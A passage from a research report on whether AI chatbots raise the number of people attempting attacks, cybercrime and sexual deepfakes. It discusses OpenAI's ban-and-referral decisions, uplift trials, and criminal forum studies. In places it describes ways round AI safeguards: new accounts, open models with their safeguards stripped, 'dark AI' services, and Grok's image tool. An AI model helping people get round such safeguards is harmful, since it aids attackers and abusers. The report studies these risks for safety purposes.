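O'Leary (2026) gave OpenAI's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the shooter's account, and reviewers considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it in June 2025 but didn't refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral at the time. When the shooter's name became public after the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, and it gave that one to the police too.

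The first account shows that monitoring can identify a future attacker months in advance. Police also had other warnings, having visited the home several times over her mental health. At some point they seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner, about a month before the shooting according to a relative who spoke to the *Globe and Mail*. The public record doesn't show whether a report from OpenAI in June would have given the authorities a reason to keep the guns or would only have added to a file that was already worrying.

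The ban on its own did little to stop her from using ChatGPT, since she could open another account. It may have made her harder to monitor, because OpenAI didn't link the two accounts until after the attack. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the ban took some of her time, while a referral could have brought a visit from the police.

It is also unclear what ChatGPT contributed to the attack. The family of a badly wounded girl alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar "information, guidance, and assistance". In October, US prosecutors charged an American man with conspiracy, alleging that he had been in contact with Van Rootselaar during the attack and told her how to start the car she drove to the school. Leakage is useful only if the person who hears it wants to prevent the violence, and if this allegation is true, another person knew about the attack and helped with it.

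OpenAI has since relaxed its referral criteria, so its reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that they would refer the account from June 2025 if they found it today. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also asked the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year.

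OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). We would also need to know what the police found. If one in 100 of the people referred would otherwise have attacked, and the police stopped them all, 200 referrals would prevent two attacks. If the figure were one in 10,000, they would probably prevent none. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Referral outcomes would be the most useful thing to include, though even the police often can't tell whether someone they visited would have attacked.

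A lower threshold for reporting catches more attackers but also leads to more police visits to people who were never dangerous. People who expect such a visit may take their questions to a model that no company monitors, or may never confide in a chatbot that might have calmed them down. Chail said that a remark from Sarai helped him abandon his plan, and Claude often suggested crisis helplines when it refused the CCDH and CNN testers.

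### Moving to another model

The easiest response to a refusal or a ban is to open a new account or try another popular chatbot. Moving to an open-weight model takes more work but offers more privacy. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that someone who runs such a model on their own hardware needs no account, leaves no logs with a provider and can't lose access. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, two open models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

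Open models limit what commercial safeguards can achieve. In the earlier example, the attack takes six months with a protected assistant, and three people finish. If the company improves its safeguards until evasion adds nine months instead of three, the attack takes a year and only one person should finish. But if an open model also allows people to finish in six months, including the time to set it up, all three can switch to it and the improvement prevents no attacks.

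Open models also affect how uplift is calculated. Clymer and colleagues measure uplift by comparing the harm with an assistant to the harm if its developer had never released it. If the open model exists in both cases, three attacks succeed either way, so the protected assistant's uplift is zero. The developer could truthfully report that its product added no risk, even though AI as a whole had raised the number of successful attacks from one to three.

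The number of people who would switch is much less certain. *Guardrails Under Test* uses the sceptics' own argument about simple weapons to call an open model without safeguards "close to an ideal terrorist technology", because it is cheap, easy to use and hard to detect. This description is more accurate about price and privacy than about ease of use, because the largest open models need far more computing power than a person has at home, and removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. The article treats hardware as a temporary obstacle, because someone could offer an unprotected model as an online service. That would remove most of the extra effort, though users would have to trust whoever ran it.

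The known cases provide little evidence about how refusals change the number of attempts. The former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which might mean that convenience matters a great deal, even to committed fighters. But they could often get around refusals, so we can't infer from their behavior what they would have done if the commercial models had refused them reliably.

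The extra effort is most likely to deter people with weak motivation. Prevention projects against ordinary crime often produced no visible displacement, but switching to another chatbot is much easier than learning a new kind of crime. Setting up a private model is more comparable to learning a new kind of crime because it takes some skill and time. On Righetti's perseverance curve, though, a few days of setup would make almost no difference to a project that takes a year.

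AI companies could count how many users stop, rephrase the question, or return through another account after a model refuses a request on a violent subject. These counts would give the first direct evidence of how many people persist. They would still be seriously limited, because a person who gives up and a person who moves to a private model both disappear from the company's logs. A fall in violent requests after a company tightens its safeguards could mean that fewer people are preparing attacks, or only that fewer are doing so where the company can see them.

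## Evidence from common offences: cybercrime and sexual deepfakes

Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that if attempts doubled, no one could rule out chance as the cause. Cybercrime and sexual deepfakes (fake nude or sexual images of real people, made without their consent) are common enough that a change in the number of offenders should be easier to see.

Offences can increase because new people start offending or because existing offenders offend more often. Suppose 1,000 people each commit ten online frauds a year, and the total doubles to 20,000 after AI tools become available. That could mean 2,000 people committing ten frauds each, or the same 1,000 committing 20 each. Only the first case resembles a rise in the share of would-be attackers who act, since most violent attackers get only one attempt. Crime statistics are mostly counts of offences or victims, so they rarely show which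 has happened.

### Actors and attempts in the cyber risk models

The cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 treat the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year as separate factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that cybercrime was a good place to start because AI was already increasing the risk there.

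One model covers ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this model, groups of about ten criminals rent the software from a larger gang and attack small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues assume that without AI there are ten such groups, each making 200 attacks a year, and that each attack has a 6.4% chance of success and causes about $0.8 million in damage if it succeeds. Multiplying these figures gives about $102 million in damage a year.

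The table shows how the first two factors change with AI. It gives the most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attacks a year without AI, about 2,600 with the AI of October 2025 and about 4,400 with the more capable AI. Most of the increase comes from additional groups. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the last column may now be closer to reality. However, the ranges include a fall in both factors.

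The additional groups needn't contain any new criminals. Murray and colleagues assume that about 200 groups of this type already exist and that only ten of them carry out this kind of attack. If eight others switched to it, the number of actors in the model would rise from ten to 18. One of the experts they consulted raised this possibility, which would be called displacement in discussions of ordinary crime.

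Murray and colleagues approached 43 human cybersecurity experts, and nine made their own estimates for the ransomware scenario. The nine disagreed about how easily newcomers could enter the business. Some argued that the hardest part is being accepted by an established gang, rather than anything technical. One gang, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought people could start alone with old, freely available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak policing. The counterargument was that victims pay only if they believe the threat, so an unknown group has trouble collecting ransoms.

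They also disagreed about how much more often existing groups would attack. AI can greatly shorten the technical work, which takes up most of a group's time, but a group that attacks more often attracts more police attention.

The numbers in the table come from an AI model, not from these nine people. Murray and colleagues had the model play five imaginary experts and used its answers for all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated and human experts gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower. If the human experts were right, the simulated estimates may understate how many newcomers AI brings in.

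Attempts per actor was not the factor that changed most in any of the nine scenarios. The number of attacks grew most in phishing (tricking people into sending money or revealing passwords) by amateurs and in data theft by very small groups. We would expect newcomers to appear first in these two areas, but the results rest on an AI model's guesses about the effects of AI.

### Newcomers on criminal forums

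Forums where criminals trade tools and advice provide more direct evidence. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 relevant discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added a smaller sample running to July 2026.

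They found little sign that AI had made it easier for beginners to enter cybercrime. Beginners were very interested in "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards, but they mostly asked for free access and speculated about the future. Few described making anything that worked. People claiming to be the developers of one much-publicized product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Experienced programmers did report saving time, mainly on generic tasks for which they would previously have searched the web.

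AI made more difference in businesses that already depended on volume. Forum members used it to fill spam websites with text, run fake social media accounts and talk to more victims of romance scams at once. Many still complained that competition was driving down their earnings. They were mostly existing offenders using AI to increase their output, sometimes just to keep their income from falling.

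From January 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a working program with AI's help, but then found they couldn't make money from it.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web discussion site. Only 0.30% of 373,024 posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026 contained a term related to AI. These mentions became roughly 20 times as frequent after the release of ChatGPT, but 62% of them were in the hacking community. The bank fraud community had three mentions in eight years, and the money laundering community had five.

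Sundriyal and colleagues found that forum users rarely mention AI in connection with the later stages of fraud, and conclude that AI has hardly affected those stages. But a fraudster who writes every message with a chatbot has no particular reason to tell a forum, so AI use could be more common than the mentions suggest.

More seriously, both studies may miss newcomers. People used to join forums partly because they needed someone to teach them, and anyone who can now learn from a chatbot may never join. Hughes and colleagues reply that beginners value the company and status of a forum as much as the knowledge, and that a method that worked would soon be sold there. That is persuasive for people who want to belong to a hacker subculture, but less so for those who only want money or revenge.

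Other sources cover more of the crime but give less information about who commits it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, analyzed about 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams, from roughly a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. They fitted a trend to the earlier reports, then tested whether the number of reports jumped at the release and whether it grew faster afterwards. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary, both kinds of report increased.

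One criminal with a network of infected computers can generate thousands of malicious addresses, so the increase doesn't show that there were more criminals. ChatGPT's release also wasn't the only change, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks earlier, which could have affected both scams and people's willingness to report them. The FBI's count of more than 22,000 victims' complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, which Sundriyal and colleagues cite, also doesn't show how many offenders there were.

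AI companies can see what individual users do, and their threat reports describe both apparent newcomers and people already committed to offending. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone in Britain was selling ransomware they apparently couldn't have built without Claude. That person might be a newcomer, although they could also have bought ready-made code from someone else. That November, Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign in which AI mostly coordinated widely available hacking tools. The attackers were already committed, and AI increased the scale of their work.

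Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have a commercial incentive to present small experiments as major threats. Individual cases also can't show how common newcomers are. An AI company could help by reporting how many of the accounts it bans for cybercrime belong to people with no earlier sign of criminal activity, though it often wouldn't be able to tell.

### Why capability tests miss adoption

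Between 2022 and 2026, AI models became much better at programming, yet Hughes and colleagues saw no comparable change in who could commit cybercrime. They argue that laboratory demonstrations are poor predictors of what criminals will adopt. Researchers have money, time and expertise and need an attack to work only once, whereas criminals need cheap, reliable methods that fit into their existing ways of making money. For example, Rowhammer, a complex attack that exploits the physical behavior of memory chips, is well known to researchers but rarely used in ordinary cybercrime.

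Most cybercriminals, too, were held back less by programming than by the difficulty of finding customers, avoiding bans and turning stolen money into cash. They could already buy or copy scripts, website templates and stolen passwords, or rent a complete service from someone else. An AI model could double its score on a hacking test without helping with any of those three tasks.

Murray and colleagues had the same difficulty connecting test scores to their risk factors. They used two sets of hacking tasks, one from competitions and the other from real software flaws. Neither measures skill at deceiving people or negotiating a ransom, so the experts had to guess what success at the tasks implied for the number of groups that would attack.

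This argument supports waiting for more evidence more than it supports lasting reassurance. Criminals often adopt a technology after legitimate businesses have made it practical, and the spread of AI coding tools among them in early 2026 followed that pattern closely. Hughes and colleagues themselves expect new criminal markets if businesses succeed in automating whole jobs. Their data end in July 2026 and don't cover any later model. A capability test may therefore give early warning of a change in offending, even if it poorly measures how much offending has already changed.

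AI might also drive people to cybercrime by eliminating their jobs, even if it doesn't help them commit the crimes. Forum members increasingly worried about losing programming work, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud. Chatbot safeguards would not stop these developers, because they would already have the skills and their motive would come from losing work.

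### How many people make sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes differ from cybercrime because lack of skill was the obstacle to making them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) explains that people once used face-swapping programs that required considerable technical expertise. Newer image generators removed most of that work. By 2025, more than 200 "nudifier" services could turn an uploaded photograph into a fake nude within minutes, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025).

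We have better figures for the supply of tools than for the people who use them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models designed to imitate particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 examined in detail, 96% imitated women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. Many of the models seemed intended for making sexual images.

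Download counts don't show how many people downloaded the models, because one person can download many. If each user downloaded ten models, 15 million downloads would mean 1.5 million users, and if each downloaded 100, there would be 150,000. Counts of victims have a similar problem. According to news reports cited in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), people used apps such as Telegram to generate fake nudes of more than 680,000 women, but one user can target many women.

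*Behind the Deepfake* reports a survey in which 8% of British respondents said they create deepfakes. That figure includes people who make harmless ones for entertainment or education, so it is far too broad to use as a rate of sexual offending. The paper also describes another survey, in which men reported making or sharing abusive deepfakes more often than women did. We know little else about the people who make abusive deepfakes, and surveys probably miss many who don't want to admit it.

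### Did simple apps create new offenders?

Most people who make a fake nude with an app could not have made one with the earlier software. Some of them would still have offended in another way, for instance by paying someone else for a fake or sharing a real intimate photo, so the app changed only their method. The rest would not have offended without the app.

Nobody has measured how large each group is, but the spread to ordinary targets suggests that the last one is substantial. Fake images of film stars were available online long before these apps existed, but almost nobody was making them of a particular classmate or colleague. A person who wanted those had to learn a difficult program or find somebody to do it, and many people with a passing impulse would presumably have done neither.

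Paid services had reduced the effort of making sexual deepfakes before the simplest tools arrived. Hughes and colleagues found a forum advertisement from 2023 that offered to make "any girl nude" for $1 a picture, or 90 pictures for $75. The price can't have deterred many people, but a customer still had to find the forum, trust a criminal with a payment and send him a photograph of someone they knew.

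*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes later nudifier apps that advertised on large social media platforms and appeared in app stores. In one audit, searches for terms such as "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to a nudifier within the first 20 results. An advertisement can give the idea of using a nudifier to someone who wasn't looking for one. Finding the app in an ordinary store may also make using it seem more acceptable.

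In early 2026, untrained users could make sexualized images of real people with the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, until public pressure forced a change. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with the earlier paid services and argue that safeguards had kept the number of such images down, even though determined people could get around them.

In the Grok episode, as in the British gas case, access to an easy means changed suddenly while people's desires presumably did not. X could count how many accounts made such images before, during and after the period of easy access, and how many of those accounts had previously shared abusive images. If most had no such history and stopped when the feature changed, that would be strong evidence that an easy tool leads people to offend who otherwise would not. Publicity would complicate the comparison, because many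 people learned what Grok could do from the controversy.

Even without those figures, sexual deepfakes are the most convincing case of AI increasing the number of people who commit an offence. In cybercrime, the evidence points mainly to higher output from people who were already involved.

### From common offences to violence

The two offences differ from violence in what the offender has to overcome. In the threshold model, suppose the barrier to making a deepfake is 10 units of effort plus 2 of fear and guilt. An app that cuts the effort to 1 lowers the total barrier from 12 to 3. If the barrier to an attack is the same 10 units of effort plus 90 of fear and moral reluctance, an equally good assistant lowers it only from 100 to 91.

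These numbers are invented to illustrate a real difference. Someone can make a deepfake alone in a few minutes, never see the victim's distress, and tell themselves it was a joke. A person who plans to kill has to expect death or a long prison sentence, and usually has to keep wanting to do it for weeks or months. AI can't remove those obstacles by giving better instructions, so we should expect a much smaller proportional rise in attackers than in people who make deepfakes.

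The comparison is less reassuring about people who hold back because they expect to fail. In the threshold model, doubling the perceived chance of success has the same effect as halving everything that weighs against acting, including fear and guilt. Someone who is already willing to die for a cause but thinks the plan is hopeless could respond to AI help as strongly as the user of a nudifier app. Such people are probably very rare, whereas a great many people have had a passing wish to see someone naked.

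Cybercrime looks more like violence in that technical knowledge is only part of what an offender needs. A would-be ransomware criminal also needs partners and a way to collect money, and a would-be violent attacker may need materials, a place to work and access to a target. The forum evidence suggests that better advice does little for people who lack these other things.

However, AI may have added few cybercriminals because beginners could already buy almost everything they needed. Simple attacks are similar, since knives and vehicles are easy to get, but biological weapons have no comparable market in ready-made tools and rented expertise. An AI model that replaced a missing expert would help someone trying to build a biological weapon more than it helps a beginner in cybercrime, so the lack of newcomers on hacking forums is weak evidence about the most destructive kinds of attack.

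Better evidence would come from offences that demand more of a person than deepfakes or fraud but are far more common than mass-casualty attacks. Crimes such as arson and stalking usually require an offender to leave the house, risk arrest and accept that someone may be hurt. If police recorded AI use in these cases and whether the suspect had offended before, researchers could see whether easy tools have less effect on crimes that demand more of the offender.

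## What uplift studies measure

Crime records can't show whether AI caused an offence, because people choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Uplift studies avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets an AI model, but they also decide what every participant will try to do. Vaccaro and colleagues describe harmful uplift as the advantage that "a determined user" gains, so they take the user's determination as given.

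Studies from before 2025 used models that are now obsolete. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes three of them. In an MIT class exercise, chatbots named possible pandemic agents within an hour. OpenAI tested 100 people and saw at most a mild gain from GPT-4, and that gain could easily have been due to chance. RAND had teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI.

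### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants were given five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use.

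Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the procedure. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial was too small for successes this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore doesn't rule out a sizeable relative effect, but it does limit the absolute effect, with a margin of error from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's AI scenario requires ten extra successes per hundred people with STEM bachelor's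 degrees. The mid-2025 models probably fell short of that, at least with these users and in eight weeks, but newer models might not.

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to put a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a harmless protein. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Experts helped anyone who got stuck. Within two attempts, four people with AI and three without it finished the steps. A final test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without it. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

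### Trials on computers and on paper

AI made a much bigger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternately with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one coding task, with or without AI.

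Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, because its margin of error is given as an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The AI group did better on seven of the eight question sets. The exception was a long virology task for which everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, which left less for AI to find. The same ten people answered all the questions in six of the sets, so the overall figure is less reliable than one would expect from the number of questions. AI models working alone often did better than the people using them, so more skilled users might have gained more.

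Anthropic's trials tested how well participants could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. A control group drafted plans using only ordinary internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, and those written with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues say the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 a stricter safety designation, and they criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that a company's own trial is worth less if outsiders can't examine its methods.

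A ratio of scores is also different from a ratio of probabilities. If a plan improves from 20 points to 50, its score is 2.5 times as high, but if it still lacks an essential step, its chance of working is zero before and after.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger planning study of an unreleased Amazon model. In it, 527 "red teams" of non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group of teams had a search engine and no AI model, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Then 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with.

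Gupta and colleagues counted the model as giving "material uplift" in an area only if a grade rose by at least a tenth of its scale, and by more than chance would explain, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. The model met this threshold only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and when retested, it no longer met the threshold there.

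Nobody in the study revised a plan on the second day without AI, so part of the improvement after revision may have come from having another day to think. Requiring a gain in both comparisons guards against this, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect, and only lenient corrections when researchers test many outcomes at once. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect is small enough to be safe.

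### Where each study fits

The table places the studies by transition. "Fixed" means that the researchers settled the matter for everyone, so AI could not change it.

| Study | Belief to intention | Intention to preparation | Preparation to attempt | Success once trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, but people chose which tasks to start | Measured for laboratory steps |
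| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Measured for laboratory steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Measured for problems on a computer |
| Anthropic's planning trials | Fixed | Fixed | No attempt followed | Quality of plans |
| Gupta and colleagues | Fixed by a written character | Fixed | No attempt followed | Experts' estimates from plans |

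These studies estimate parts of *s*, the term for the chance that an attempt succeeds in the formula for expected attacks. They effectively set *i*, *p* and *a* to 1, because every participant has a goal, works toward it and tries to reach it.

Gupta and colleagues went furthest in fixing these things. They gave each participant a weapon, a target, a budget and a one-page profile of the attacker they were to play, including a life history and a path to radicalization. In three of the four areas, the character was a lone attacker with $7,500. The profile may help a student write a more realistic plan, but it doesn't make the student want to kill anyone.

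The Anthropic and Amazon trials measure how well people plan, which is part of preparation, after someone has told them to. They don't measure how many people who intend an attack would begin preparing. The experts in the Amazon study also judged how likely each plan was to end in the release of a weapon. The averages for plans written with AI ranged from 7% for biological weapons to 23% for radiological ones. Gupta and colleagues compared these figures with the share of known historical attempts that had ended in an attack, so the comparison covers only people who try.

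Hong and colleagues came closest to observing a decision to start. Their participants could work on several tasks in any order, within limits, and more of the AI group began tasks. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. However, participants had to grow cells successfully before they could begin the virus task, and more of the AI group had done so, so some of the extra starts followed from earlier success. Participants had also already agreed to work in the laboratory before they chose between tasks.

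### How volunteers differ from attackers

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 or $50 an hour. Pay retains people who would otherwise lose interest. In the laboratory trial, 84% of participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions over eight weeks. On Righetti's perseverance curve, only half of those who work for one month continue for a second.

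Paying participants can hide one of the main ways AI might help, which is by keeping people from quitting. Suppose that unpaid people try a hard project, and that anyone who keeps going to the end has a 10% chance of success. Without AI, 20 out of 100 keep going and two succeed. With AI, 40 keep going and four succeed, so AI doubles the number of successes purely by preventing people from quitting. If pay keeps 84 people going in both groups, about eight succeed in each and the study finds no uplift. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 13 of 77 people with AI and 12 of 76 without it left early or missed too many sessions. Because pay gave both groups a reason to stay, these similar rates don't show how AI affects perseverance.

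Pay can also be too weak a motive for study participants. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety tests give false comfort because they are based on the assumption that hands-on skill is hard to acquire. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complicated chemistry to build a bomb. A student paid by the hour has less reason than he did to keep repeating a failed experiment, so a trial may understate what the most committed attackers can achieve. But one successful case can't show how often equally committed people fail. Someone that determined would also probably have made an attempt without AI, so the example is more useful for estimating the harm an attack might do than the number of attackers.

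Volunteers face no legal danger and can ask an AI model anything without worrying that the company will report them. In the laboratory trial, the safety filters were also off. These conditions exaggerate the help that a nervous person would get from a commercial chatbot. Hong and colleagues also provided an equipped laboratory and did not test whether participants could buy the materials, so success looks easier than it would be for someone working in secret. These choices could bias the comparison between groups in either direction. If AI is good at helping people get materials, leaving out that task understates uplift, but if that task stops most people regardless of what AI they have, uplift in the laboratory overstates the effect on attacks.

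One rule in that trial did imitate secrecy by letting participants read online forums but not post questions or ask anyone for advice. A lone attacker might avoid asking too, because questions could expose the plan. For an attacker with knowledgeable friends, though, the rule would make working without AI look too hard and the benefit of AI look too large.

Supervision usually makes success look easier, since staff prevent accidents that could injure an attacker or attract attention. It can also shrink the measured benefit of AI. In the Los Alamos pilot, four of the five people without AI failed their first attempt, as did two of the five with AI. An expert then helped people who were stuck, and the group without AI needed more help. All six people who failed tried again, as the design intended, whereas an attacker who fails may give up.

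A trial's time limit can make AI assistance look more or less useful than it is. Suppose a project takes seven weeks with AI and ten weeks without. In a six-week trial, nobody in either group succeeds. In an eight-week trial, everyone with AI succeeds and nobody else does. In a 12-week trial, everyone succeeds, so the two groups have the same success rate. Attackers may have longer than eight weeks, but saving three weeks still matters if many of them would have given up or been arrested during those extra weeks.

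Participants may also be more able than most would-be attackers. Those in the laboratory trial averaged about 115 on a reasoning test where the general average is 100, and half were studying biological sciences. Their ability and training probably raise success in both groups. They may also increase the benefit of AI, because Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training can ask better questions and judge the answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify which people, tasks and AI systems their findings cover, and treat a single study as evidence about that combination only.

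### Why developers test capability first

Researchers can test capability ethically by replacing a dangerous virus with a harmless one and measuring how well people handle it. They have no harmless substitute for testing whether someone would decide to commit murder. Researchers can also test capability before anyone outside the company uses the model, and Amazon's study led to changes before broader release. Evidence about real attackers is available only after some of them have attacked.

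Developers also control what their models can help with, but they can do little about the grievances that make people want to attack. A test is more useful to developers if it measures something they can change.

If the threshold model is right, more people attempt an attack when their chance of success rises. An uplift study that measures success may therefore measure one cause of additional attempts, though it doesn't count the attempts.

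Low success rates also limit how much harm extra attempts can do. If people with the best available AI still succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts at a biological attack, 100 attempts a year would produce one success a decade on average. A developer with good evidence of such a low rate could be fairly relaxed about not knowing the attempt rate. This reasoning works for difficult weapons but not for shootings or vehicle attacks, where people often succeed without technical help and the harm depends mostly on how many try.

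### What a result on success leaves open

AI could increase the number of attempted attacks even if an uplift study finds that it doesn't improve success. If attackers' chance of success stayed the same, a perfect uplift study would find a ratio of success rates of exactly 1, whether AI doubled the number of people who try or halved it.

People may start because they expect more from AI than it delivers. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped, so by the end many of those without AI were overestimating it. Like them, a would-be attacker deciding whether to start doesn't yet know how useful AI is in practice. The comparison is imperfect because those participants had spent weeks struggling with a difficult task and had good reason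 to wish for more help.

A large gain in success may not lead to more attempts. Zhang and colleagues' result would be alarming if many people were holding back only because they couldn't solve biology problems, but the study can't show how many are.

AI assistance may also make people more confident but less likely to persevere. At every checkpoint in Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with AI were more confident than those without it. Both groups were overconfident. On answers they were 100% sure of, participants scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it. But an automated analysis of participants' written comments found more frustration in the AI group. Greater confidence might lead more people to start a project, and greater frustration might lead more of them to abandon it.

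Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict the uplift of new models from their scores on standard tests, because human studies take months and models change faster than that. The predictions would be available sooner, but they would still cover only the success of people who try. Trials with more participants or newer models would have the same limitation.

### Designs that would come closer

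The simplest improvement is to let people give up. Researchers could pay everyone a fixed sum at the start, let them leave whenever they liked, and record when they stopped and what had just gone wrong. Detecting a fall in quitting from 50% to 40% would require about 390 people in each group. Existing designs already contain parts of this. Zhang and colleagues let people stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, and Chan and colleagues recommend measuring recovery from failure separately.

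Records of quitting could also help researchers choose the size of a study's AI group. Under the Los Alamos pilot's rule of thumb, the group should be about as large as 1 divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the study needs at least 100 people with AI. Nobody has measured the chance for attackers, so researchers have to guess it. Records of quitting would give them a starting point, but someone who gives up on a tedious legal experiment risks nothing by continuing. The records therefore couldn't show how fear of prison, or second thoughts about killing people, would affect an attacker.

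Researchers could ask participants to estimate their chance of finishing the whole project at three points: before they use AI, after an hour with it, and after their first failure. A small payment for accurate predictions would encourage honest answers. If people's estimates tripled while their success rate stayed the same, AI would be encouraging them far more than helping them. Another group could read a news story about AI's abilities without using a model, which would help separate the effect of publicity from that of assistance.

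Asking participants how likely they would be to succeed with and without AI assistance would measure the perceived chance of success in the threshold model. It wouldn't show how many people have a threshold between the two estimates. Most participants wouldn't commit an attack however likely it was to succeed, so even if their estimates changed a lot, we would learn little about the few people who might.

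**Letting people choose the task.** Suppose each participant can keep $20 or give it up to attempt a difficult task that pays $200 for success. Someone who cares only about the average payout should try if their chance of success is above 10%. Researchers could test whether AI access makes more people try. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20% and the share of people who tried from 30% to 45%, then *k*, which links attempts to the chance of success, would be about 0.6 in this experiment. Adding an easy task with a small prize would show whether AI leads people to choose more ambitious projects or only to attempt more projects.

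Researchers could also test whether AI assistance affects the decision to take part. Amazon's recruiters invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. If half of a similar set of invitations had promised help from an AI model, the recruiters could have detected a rise in registrations from about 29% to 32%. Such experiments would give the first real estimates of how assistance affects people's willingness to start something hard. But a person who risks $20 isn't overcoming a moral objection or accepting the danger of death, so we couldn't use the same value of *k* for violence.

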